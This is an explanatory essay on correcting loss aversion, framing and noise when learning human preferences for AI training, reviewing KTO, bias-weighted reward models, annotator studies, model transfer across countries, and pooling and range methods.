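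Health economists later moved towards measuring the biases themselves. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) found considerable loss aversion and probability weighting for years of life. They compared the gamble with the time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life with the condition. The two methods gave significantly different values before correction, and the differences disappeared for every condition afterwards. They still called for further validation, since two methods can give the same wrong value. In *The corrective approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), the same team wrote that unresolved issues limited the use of corrected values in policy, though they favoured using them once validated. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) corrected each person's answers using that person's own loss aversion and discounting, which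 makes the Californian medians unnecessary.

### Loss aversion as a training setting

The health economists remove loss aversion from people's answers to find the underlying value. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) instead uses prospect theory to train language models. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, treats gains and losses as part of how people experience a model's answers, and trains the model to do well by that measure.

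The training data consist of single answers that somebody has marked as good or bad. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how much likelier the model is to produce it than it was before training. Let z be the average of r over the answers the model now gives. The method assigns these values, and training pushes their total up:

value of a good answer = λ_D · logistic(b(r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_U · logistic(b(z − r))

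The reference point z, the curve that flattens out on both sides of it, and the separate weights for good and bad answers come from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power curve with a logistic one because the exponent made training unstable, and the setting b controls how quickly the new curve flattens. They left out probability weighting because a person who reads one answer never sees the probabilities of the others.

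Despite its name, the method gives losses no extra weight by default, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. The weights mainly serve to balance the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, so with ten bad answers for every good one, λ_D should be between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1. Once the data are balanced, gains count at least as much as losses. In one experiment, making bad answers count double lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, and on school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 47.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that more weight on bad answers may help with tasks such as preventing toxic output. Developers choose these weights to improve a model's test scores, so the weights are not estimates of anybody's loss aversion.

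The method matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains on pairwise comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison it scored 13.5 points higher on the mathematics problems, but a higher mathematics score is poor evidence that the curve describes how people feel about answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a curve for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". They ask how the right curve varies between individuals and settings, and suggest that developers should choose one deliberately for each.

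Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under the default settings, if most annotators prefer answer A to answer B and a minority prefers B, each training step makes A more likely relative to B. They acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that the people who supply the usual preference data do not represent the wider population. If annotators in two countries disagree because a wording sounds like a loss in one language but not in the other, the model learns the answer preferred in the country with more annotators.

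Later researchers have extended the method to new tasks. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. Ethayarajh and colleagues described prospect theory's influence on machine learning as muted and concentrated in robotics. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also lists reinforcement learning, market and mechanism design, and resource allocation. Tung and colleagues simulated a robot among pedestrians, with λ set to 2.25. Their simulation is closer to a fixed correction in the strict sense, because the learner uses this textbook value to infer rewards from choices.

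### Giving less weight to answers that look biased

Developers who train language models on comparisons typically make no correction for particular biases. They set the rationality parameter β to one value for all annotators and all questions, as Horter and colleagues point out. Their alternative is to ask a second language model, the judge, how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each comparison. If D is that probability, the comparison gets its own β:

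β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ at 0.5 and k at 10, β is 0.95 for a comparison with a D of 0.2 and 0.05 for one with a D of 0.8. The judge assesses the answer the annotator chose, so an annotator who is not fooled by a misleading question keeps a high β.

Adjusting β can help the reward model learn the correct answer even when most annotators get it wrong. Suppose three annotators pick the biased answer and one picks the correct answer. At the start of training, each comparison influences the reward model in proportion to its β. If β is the same for everyone, the biased answer has three times the influence of the correct one, whatever the value of β. With the adjusted values, the three biased choices have a combined influence of 0.14, compared with 0.95 for the correct one.

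Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the tendency to stick with a first impression. The larger set, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, they paired a biased answer with a correct or least biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

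| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | about 41 |
| Three biased labels in four, same β for all | about 1.7 | 9 to 10 |
| Three biased labels in four, adjusted β | 67.6 | 49.2 |

The gain over the untrained model was statistically significant for CogBias but not for BRU, which had only 21 test questions. The method also helped when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one, scoring 53.5 per cent against 1.8 per cent for a fixed β.

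Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels in these experiments rather than collecting them from human annotators. They therefore knew which answers were mistakes, but nobody knows whether Maria's refusal to risk her rent is one. BRU's eight biases do not include loss aversion, probability weighting or framing. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. For most of those experiments, it is uncertain whether the findings hold across cultures.

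The method also depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. On CogBias, the judge recognised 21 of the biases more than 85 per cent of the time, and the trained model improved on a fixed β by over 80 points for all of these. For four biases that the judge could barely detect, the improvement was at most one point. For some biases, the judge consistently mistook the correct answer for the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdict. A developer using the method in another country would need someone to decide which answers were correct there.

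Horter and colleagues say that the best values of θ and k "may shift across datasets or annotator populations", depending on how prone to bias the annotators are. They didn't test this, but the formula could give some populations too little weight. If the judge gives typical answers from one country a D of 0.3 and typical answers from another 0.6, the settings above produce a β of 0.88 for the first country and 0.27 for the second. Each annotator in the first country then has more than three times as much influence on the reward model as one in the second. That might be reasonable if the second group made more mistakes, but the same thing would happen if the judge simply found their reasons unfamiliar.

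A lower β also can't reverse a bias. In Elena's case, it would make the learner less confident about her €20 asking price but would not move the estimate towards €16.67. The method therefore works best when some annotators don't have the bias and their answers can outweigh the rest. If everyone in a population asks for too much, the learner has no unbiased answers to use.

### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

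All these methods assume that people gave their labels for a reason, or would at least recognise them as their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 annotators recruited on the research platform Prolific. The annotators compared pairs of answers from a language model, picked the better one and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report the swap in 91 per cent of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never reported one.

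One annotator chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other response in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information". Some other annotators gave explanations that still matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed.

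The swap result is a reason not to assume that every label expresses a settled preference, though failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. A person may choose carefully between two unfamiliar texts and soon forget the details, or may notice the swap and decide not to mention it. The result also counts against checking a label by asking annotators to justify it, because they wrote explanations of similar length whether or not the page showed their real choice.

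Wu then trained reward models on data in which some labels were reversed at random. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 per cent of labels were reversed for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Accuracy on new comparisons, the usual quality check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the small model when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

Errors did more harm in close comparisons. Reversing the 30 per cent of comparisons where the two answers were nearly equal changed the small model's preference in 40 per cent of pairs, while reversing the clearest ones changed it in 23 per cent. This matters for comparisons between populations, because framing and loss aversion also change choices mainly when the options are close. A developer who found similar accuracy in two countries could not conclude that the labels were equally good in both. Wu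 did not compare populations, so the experiment does not show whether annotators in some places are easier to mislead.

### One model, 44 groups of people

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from economics. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected valuations of gambles from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, including 30 national samples from l'Haridon and Vieider. They fitted models to one group and used them to predict the valuations of another. They compared prospect theory and expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, with two flexible algorithms that assume no theory of choice. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

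When models were tested on the same group they were fitted to, the two flexible algorithms did slightly better than the economic models. Both beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, and prospect theory's errors were on average 6 per cent larger than the random forest's.

The order changed when the models were applied to a new group. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the smallest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means the transferred model did as well as the best directly fitted one. In the middle 90 per cent of pairings, prospect theory scored between 1.02 and 2.62 and the random forest between 1.02 and 6.42. Both could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest sometimes failed badly.

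Andrews and colleagues found that this result arose because different papers used different gambles, so it doesn't show that prospect theory captures something universal about people. When they repeated the test with only the 30 national samples, almost all of which had valued the same 27 gambles, the range of errors was practically the same for every model. The random forest's earlier errors therefore came more from new gambles than from new people.

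They illustrate this with someone who values an even chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility and a simple decision tree can both fit that answer exactly. If someone in a new group values the same gamble at $4, both models predict $3 and are wrong by a dollar. But suppose the new person faces a different gamble, which pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.80 because it has a rule that connects one gamble to another. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3 again.

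Andrews and colleagues checked the explanation by trying to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, using information about the gambles but not the participants' answers. Their predictions had 70 per cent less error than a constant guess. The random forest did worst relative to prospect theory after training on three groups whose gambles all had the same prizes. A simple rule based on this feature predicted that the random forest's error would be about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of those groups, and 1.4 times after training on any other.

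A model based on a sensible theory handles unfamiliar questions better than one without, but the theory gives it no particular advantage in predicting unfamiliar people. A preference learner usually has to deal with both at once. It might learn from a German student's answers about lotteries and then have to interpret an Ethiopian trader's choice of suppliers.

The test also leaves out loss aversion. Andrews and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory whose value function can bend differently for gains and losses but has no loss-aversion parameter, λ. This parameter would have cancelled out of l'Haridon and Vieider's 27 gambles anyway. Prospect theory's good performance in this test is therefore no reason to expect a λ of 2.25 to work in other countries.

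### Models learned from thousands of gambles

Researchers can also let an algorithm learn how people choose from a very large dataset. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued that a shortage of data had held this approach back, since human choices are noisy. They assembled more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 decision problems, and first trained their neural networks on choices generated by existing psychological models.

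Even a large dataset can have peculiarities. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on a version of this online dataset with models trained on a laboratory study of Israeli students. Models trained on one dataset did not predict choices in the other well. The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, including in problems where one option was better in every respect. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose more randomly, so they added noise to the predictions of a network trained on the laboratory data. With the noise added, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

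Random answers can therefore look like evidence for a new theory of choice, just as they can look like probability weighting on a choice list. Because the two groups differ in country as well as setting, a developer could also mistake the gap between them for a cultural difference. The laboratory model needed a different β, and changing its account of how people weigh gains, losses or probabilities would have been a mistake.

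*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), by Ori Plonsky and colleagues, grew out of a competition to predict choices between gambles. The winning entry fed the predictions of a psychological theory into a machine-learning algorithm, which learned when to rely on them. In the 2025 journal version, Plonsky and colleagues report that this hybrid predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and generalised well to experiments it was not trained on. This fits Andrews and colleagues' explanation, because the theory gives the algorithm information about how one gamble relates to another. The new experiments differed in tasks and procedures, so this result does not test transfer between cultures.

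The largest model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a general language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment, and it kept its advantage when Binz and colleagues changed a task's cover story or structure. They acknowledge that the training data lean heavily towards WEIRD populations. The new participants came from the same populations, so we can't infer from Centaur's success with them how accurate it would be in rural Ethiopia.

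### Language models as models of people

An ordinary language model can also serve as a bias model if a developer asks it to predict what a person would choose or to infer preferences from a person's choice. Its assumptions about human behaviour then come from its training data, and nobody has written down the values of λ or β that they imply.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to always picking the option with the higher average payoff than to people's actual choices. A preference learner that made the same assumption would be using the first bias model discussed above, in which everyone chooses whatever is best for them. Liu and colleagues also found that the models interpreted other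 people's choices much as human observers do, because people expect one another to be rational too. An assistant could therefore sound perceptive about its user while overestimating how rational the user is, as human observers do.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic problems from psychology. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. Newer and larger models answered more rationally on ten questions about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, and its predecessor got two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more human.

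The two results are compatible if models repeat the well-known answers to famous problems but calculate the average payoff for gambles that are new to them. Bini and colleagues also defined a "human-like" answer as the majority answer in the original experiments, so a high score means only that a model answers like most of those participants. Both teams tested models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

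Framing effects vary widely between large language models. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked six models to choose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios, including a version of the disease problem. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains reduced the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 79 in Llama 4 Maverick. The average effect among people in 47 countries during the pandemic was equivalent to about 30 points.

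The effect also depended on what other information a model had. Before choosing, the models could open cards with details about each option, such as its cost or its worst case. With four cards, the gap shrank from 62 points to 4 in GPT-4.1 but grew from 60 to 66 in GPT-4o-mini. The cards' content may explain part of the change, since most cards counted against the risky option. A developer who used one of these models to estimate how strongly wording affects people could get very different answers by switching models or adding background information. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a study of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not.

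Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed how easily a model's loss aversion follows the research it is given. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 to answer coin-flip questions using only the summary of a scientific article. After a summary of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports a λ of 1.96, GPT-4o's choices implied a λ of 1.79. After a summary of a reanalysis that put λ at 1.07, its choices implied 1.04. Without any article, the figure was 1.09. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. The instruction to use only the article probably exaggerates the effect, since following it required the models to rely on the article.

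In another experiment, with no such instruction, Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented study to Qwen, saying either that most people disliked losses or that most tolerated them. Qwen's loss-aversion parameter, λ, was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. It made no difference whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43. A model adapted to a new country by showing it a local study may therefore adopt the result of a small, unreliable sample as readily as that of a large one. If it has been given only studies of American students, it may apply their level of loss aversion to everyone.

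The same paper also tests whether models infer a preference from a choice that has another explanation. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice is not evidence of which currency people like. GPT-4o nevertheless inferred every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

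### Predicting a choice and inferring a value

None of these transfer tests measured whether a model inferred people's preferences correctly in another culture. Andrews and colleagues predicted how people valued gambles, and the learned models were tested on predicting choices. As the example of Elena and Jonas showed, a learner can predict both people's choices perfectly and still be wrong about how much each values their time.

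Prediction tests can also make a serious error in the bias model look small. In l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates, an even chance of €20 is worth €11.09 to a typical Ethiopian student and €8.94 to a typical German one. Suppose Ethiopian students' valuations have a standard deviation of €4. A model that uses the Ethiopian average to predict them will have a root-mean-square error of €4. A model that uses the German figure will have an error of €4.54, only 14 per cent more, because most of the error comes from differences between individuals that neither model can predict.

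In the earlier coat example, by contrast, using the German weighting curve overstated the coat's value to the Ethiopian student by 24 per cent, and collecting more answers would not remove that error.

An experimenter could test inference directly by using goods whose value is known. Participants in two countries could receive tokens that the experimenter promises to buy back for €20 each, and then choose between sure amounts of money and gambles that pay in tokens. A learner calibrated in the first country would estimate the value of a token from the choices made in the second, without being given the buy-back price. Repeating this with gambles that combine gains and losses would test λ as well.

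Such an experiment would show how much a bias model fitted in Germany distorts values inferred in Ethiopia. It would work only for things with a price that everyone knows and trusts. The experimenter can promise to buy back a token for €20, but can't set the value of Maria's flat or half an hour of Elena's time.

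## Methods that let the correction vary between people

A developer can estimate a separate bias model for each group or person instead of using one for everyone, or can avoid settling on a single value. These options need different data, and each relies on an assumption that may fail when the developer applies the system to a new population.

| Method | What the developer assumes | Data needed | How it fails |
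|---|---|---|---|
| Group correction | People within a group are alike | A representative sample of each group | Misjudges anyone far from the group average |
| Partial pooling | The group's average and spread are right | A group sample and some answers from each person | Pulls everyone towards a wrong average |
| Joint learning of values and β | All annotators want the same things | Many comparisons from each annotator | Treats different values as unreliability |
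| Calibration tasks | People show the same bias in the task as elsewhere | A few answers in pursuit of a known goal | The bias changes with the task |
| Several frames | The anomaly pushes answers in different directions in different frames | The same question at least twice | Leaves little data on people with strong anomalies |
| A range of values | The true bias lies within the range | Defensible limits for the bias | The range is too wide to guide a decision, or misses the truth |

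### Partial pooling

Suppose a few coin flips put a user's λ at 1.1. The user may be less loss-averse than most people, or may have misread a question. Partial pooling estimates a person's parameter by combining their own data with the average of their group:

estimate = w × own measurement + (1 − w) × group mean

w = P ÷ (P + E/n)

Here P is the variance of the true λ between people, E is the variance of the error in one measurement, and n is the number of measurements.

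Suppose the group mean is 2.0, the standard deviation between people is 0.8, and a single measurement has an error of 1.2. Then P is 0.64 and E is 1.44, so a single measurement gets a weight of 0.31 and the estimate for this user is 1.72. If 1.1 is instead the mean of four measurements, the weight rises to 0.64 and the estimate falls to 1.42. If the user asks €20 for half an hour, the learner infers a value of €11.61 after one measurement and €14.04 after four.

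The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in λ under these assumptions.

| Estimate based on | One measurement | Four measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| The group mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial pooling | 0.67 | 0.48 |

With one measurement, a learner that uses only the person's own answers does worse than one that treats everybody as average. The example's weight of 0.31 is not far from what real data imply. Repeated measurements in the American coin-flip survey had a correlation of 0.38, which implies a weight of about 0.38 if error caused all of the change between measurements.

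Now suppose the mean of 2.0 came from students abroad, and the mean in Elena's country is 1.2. Even if one measurement correctly puts her λ at 1.2, pooling raises the estimate to 1.75. The learner then values her half hour at €11.40 instead of €16.67. With four equally accurate measurements, the estimate falls to 1.49 and the value rises to €13.44.

Pooling towards a wrong mean still gives a lower squared error than ignoring the group, provided the mean is off by less than √(P + E/n). That limit is 1.44 with one measurement and 1.0 with four. National estimates of λ in l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment ran from 1.47 to 2.88, so a mean borrowed from the wrong end of that range would be off by 1.41. Pooling towards it would be slightly better than ignoring the group with one measurement and worse with four. Even when pooling reduces squared error, a wrong mean shifts a whole population's estimates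 in the same direction. This distorts comparisons between populations however many users answer, whereas measurement errors largely cancel across many users.

Better questions make estimates for each person rely less on the group mean. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) introduced DOSE in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*. DOSE starts with a prior distribution for a person's parameters and chooses each question based on their earlier answers, as in the American coin-flip survey. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that its estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods in simulations, and that in a survey of 2,000 Americans they were also more stable over time and quicker to collect. If "twice as accurate" means half the error, one DOSE measurement is as informative as four ordinary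 ones in the example above.

The prior in DOSE plays the same role as the group mean, so it too can come from the wrong population. Students were more loss-averse than the American public, so a developer who took the prior from studies of students would need more answers from each American to outweigh it.

Some researchers pool information about values instead of biases. Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of reward functions from all annotators and represents each person as a weighted mixture of those functions. A newcomer then only has to supply enough comparisons to fit their weights. The method fails if no mixture matches the newcomer's values, which is more likely if the original annotators all came from one country. It also has no separate term for loss aversion, so it would treat any loss aversion in the newcomer's choices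 as part of their values.

### Learning values and reliability together

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three influential projects on training language models assumed a single kind of annotator, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time. Joint learning estimates the rewards together with a separate rationality parameter β for each annotator.

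Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that estimating β requires a task whose reward is already known. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ratios between annotators' βs can be estimated without such a task, provided that the annotators share the same values. Suppose that, on similar comparisons, Ana picks the first answer 95 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds of their choices are about 3 and 1. If the first answer is better by the same amount for both, Ana's β is three times Ben's, whatever that amount is. But the percentages would be the same if Ana and Ben had equal βs and Ana cared three times as much about the difference.

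Freedman and colleagues use the same principle to estimate each person's β from a pair of items that everyone compares. In a simulation with two people whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate, and it is good enough to tell a random chooser from a fairly reliable one, but it is too rough to detect modest differences between populations.

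In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested joint learning on questions with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 online workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Joint learning ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, against 79.01 per cent for the ordinary formula with one β. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59 and 68.04 per cent.

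These gains are small, perhaps partly because the creators of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed obvious comparisons. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44 per cent of the workers, joint learning still performed well and the ordinary formula did much worse. In other simulations, accuracy fell as each worker made fewer comparisons.

A photographed person has one true age, but people in two countries may disagree about which answer is more polite. Shejole and colleagues let an annotator's β fall to −1, to represent a saboteur who tends to pick the worse item. Suppose 80 annotators prefer blunt answers and 20 prefer tactful ones. If the learner assumes that everyone has the same values, it can fit the data by giving the 20 a negative β, which makes their votes for tact count as evidence that bluntness is better.

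FactorBT, a rival method in the same tests, comes closer to correcting a systematic bias. It assumes that workers sometimes respond to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, and estimates how susceptible each worker is. A developer could treat an option's wording as such a feature and estimate a separate framing effect for each person. FactorBT scored 79.16 per cent on the faces and 69.47 per cent on the passages, about the same as joint learning. However, the developer must decide in advance which features should not affect people's choices, and the doctor's choice of words might contain a hint that should affect them.

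Other recent methods vary the correction in finer ways:

- Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate one person's utility curve together with the size of that person's random errors, which avoids the need for shared values. The method assumes that people weight probabilities as stated, so probability weighting would distort the curve.
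- *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature of every question its own β, so that a robot can model a person who ignored some features when answering. The robot sets these values itself, according to what it expects the person to notice.
- Horter and colleagues set β for each answer with a language-model judge.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner already knows everyone's β and has to decide whom to ask. They simulated 21 people with β values from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants. The learner did better when it asked the person whose answer was expected to reduce its error the most than when it always asked the most consistent person. It started with consistent people to learn which features made a restaurant better, then moved on to less consistent people, whose occasional mistakes showed how much each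 feature mattered. A developer who drops a population because its answers are noisy may therefore lose useful information. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for systematic biases.

### Calibration tasks

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β during a short calibration phase. The experimenter assigns a goal, such as reaching squares of a certain colour on a grid, and observes how well the person pursues it. In their simulations, each person gave five responses for each of four assigned goals. The learner then used the fitted β to infer an unknown goal from five more responses.

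When noise was the only flaw in people's choices, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. For very noisy people, it worked much better than the usual default of 1. Fitting β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances, partly because their best-fitting β changed from one goal to the next. Probability weighting also distorts how people respond to chances, so it may be equally hard to correct by fitting β.

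Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that overestimates β treats mistakes as deliberate choices. A developer who calibrates β on students risks overestimating it for the general public, whose answers were less consistent in the Dutch panel.

Ghosal's team also tried calibration on seven real people, who steered across a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the steering but made no difference for the comparisons, which people found easy. The study is too small to show whether calibration works equally well in different populations.

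An assigned goal works only if people adopt it. Someone told to earn points may not mind losing them, so a test of loss aversion needs to use something the participant would mind losing. Even then, the result may apply only to similar losses, since the European car buyers were far more loss-averse about goods than about coin flips for a few euros.

### The same question in two frames

A developer can also look for an anomaly by asking one question in two ways. Elena would give up half an hour for €20. Suppose the assistant also asks how much she would pay to gain half an hour. The money is now the loss, so with a half hour worth €16.67 and a λ of 1.2, she will pay up to €16.67 ÷ 1.2, or €13.89. Jonas, with a half hour worth €8.89 and a λ of 2.25, will pay up to €3.95.

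| | Lowest price to give up half an hour | Highest price to gain half an hour | Whole-euro prices with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | €20 | €13.89 | €14 to €19 |
| Jonas | €20 | €3.95 | €4 to €19 |

At €10, Elena would refuse to sell the half hour and would agree to buy it, so both answers imply that it is worth more to her than the money. At €25, both answers imply that the money is worth more. At €16, she would neither sell nor buy, so her answers contradict each other. A cautious learner would keep only the answers that agree and conclude that her half hour is worth between €13.89 and €20.

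For Jonas, the same rule leaves everything between €3.95 and €20 open. At whole-euro prices below €20, the learner discards 16 of Jonas's answers and 6 of Elena's. If loss aversion is stronger in Jonas's country, the developer will learn less about what people there want.

A learner willing to assume more can use the conflicting answers as well. Elena's selling price is λ times the true value, and her buying price is the true value divided by λ. Multiplying the prices cancels λ:

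value = √(selling price × buying price)

This gives €16.67 for Elena and €8.89 for Jonas without any coin flips. But these values are correct only if λ is the same for time and money, and if loss aversion is an error that causes the whole gap between the prices. Where haggling is common, people may open with a high selling price and a low buying price for tactical reasons, and the formula would give a high λ for everyone who bargains.

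Agreement between frames is weaker evidence if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Asking the questions weeks apart would help, though tastes may change in the meantime. Two frames can also share a bias. The commuter who learned to think badly of the worse of two excellent cafés may undervalue it however the question is worded.

### A range instead of a number

If the developer can't measure Elena's λ but is confident that it lies between 1 and 3, her €20 asking price implies that the half hour is worth between €6.67 and €20. That range is precise enough for many decisions. The table shows whether an assistant should pay for a delivery that saves her half an hour.

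| Delivery fee | If λ = 1 (worth €20) | If λ = 2 (worth €10) | If λ = 3 (worth €6.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| €9 | Buy | Buy | Refuse |
| €12 | Buy | Refuse | Refuse |
| €22 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the fee is below €6.67 or above €20, the decision is the same across the whole range. In between, the assistant could ask Elena. If asking takes a minute of her time, that minute is worth between 22 and 67 cents, a thirtieth of the value of the half hour. At a fee of €12, a wrong purchase could waste up to €5.33 and a wrong refusal could cost her up to €8, so the question is worth a minute. At €19.50, refusing could cost her at most 50 cents, so the assistant should refuse without asking. If it can't ask, one cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible loss by buying only when the fee is below €13.33, the midpoint of the range.

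A range also prevents false comparisons. If Jonas's λ could also be anywhere from 1 to 3, his half hour might be worth anywhere from a third to three times as much as Elena's, so the assistant has no basis for putting either first in a queue. If local measurements narrow her λ to between 1 and 1.5 and his to between 2 and 3, her half hour is worth at least €13.33 and his at most €10. The order is then clear, provided neither would endorse extra weight on losses.

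Some learners replace the range with a probability distribution. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a machine that estimates a person's utility function first from 8 preferences and then from 30. Its average estimate reproduces the person's preferences but still differs from the function that generated them. Preferences alone do not identify that function, so the machine keeps a distribution over possible utility functions.

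Keeping a distribution over a person's possible values does not protect a learner from a wrong bias model. Barnett and colleagues prove that a learner's beliefs converge on the true values if people are Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows their β. If the learner assumes the wrong λ, the same updating will make it nearly certain of a wrong value, so the model has to include uncertainty about λ from the start.

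The limits of the range are also assumptions. A range from 1 to 3 excludes the roughly half of American adults who are loss-tolerant. Reducing the lower limit to 0.57 would include some of them, but it would raise the highest value of the half hour to €35, and the assistant would be unable to decide at many more fees.

### Objections to correcting by group

Correcting by group is the easiest of these methods to apply, and often the only one available for a new user who has not answered any questions. However, a system that assumes someone is loss-averse because of their nationality is stereotyping them, even if the national average is accurate.

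The group correction will also often be wrong. Suppose λ is normally distributed in both countries, with a mean of 1.2 in Elena's, 2.0 in Jonas's, and a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. A randomly chosen person from her country will have a higher λ than one from his about 24 per cent of the time, and the group correction would then get the order of these two people wrong.

Estimating β by group could also remove some groups' perspectives from the data. Freedman and colleagues warn that β could be correlated with education, seniority or cultural background, so a system that directs its questions to the people it estimates to be most rational may stop consulting certain groups. They suggest setting fairness limits on how a system allocates its questions and auditing estimates of β for demographic bias.

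Privacy is a reason to avoid asking for nationality or ethnicity, but individual corrections also reveal private information. A seller who knew that Jonas was unusually afraid of losses could exploit that fear by warning him that an offer was about to expire. Jonas's own loss-aversion parameter, λ, is more useful to the seller than his country's average.

Dividing by national averages also treats people unequally. If Elena and Jonas both ask for €20, the assistant values her half hour at €16.67 and his at €10. Jonas could reasonably object that his half hour counted for less even though he gave the same answer.

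But a single correction also treats groups unequally. When most users come from Jonas's country, people in Elena's country bear most of the error, even though everyone faces the same formula. No common λ is equally accurate for everyone when the groups differ, so a developer has to choose between equal accuracy and applying the same rule to everyone.

Partial pooling eases this conflict, because the influence of the group shrinks as a person answers more questions. With the numbers above, the group mean has a weight of 69 per cent after one measurement, 36 per cent after four and about 10 per cent after 20. A developer could also leave nationality out and pool everyone towards one worldwide mean. If country accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in λ, this raises the typical error from 0.67 to 0.75 with one measurement, but only from 0.48 to 0.51 with four.

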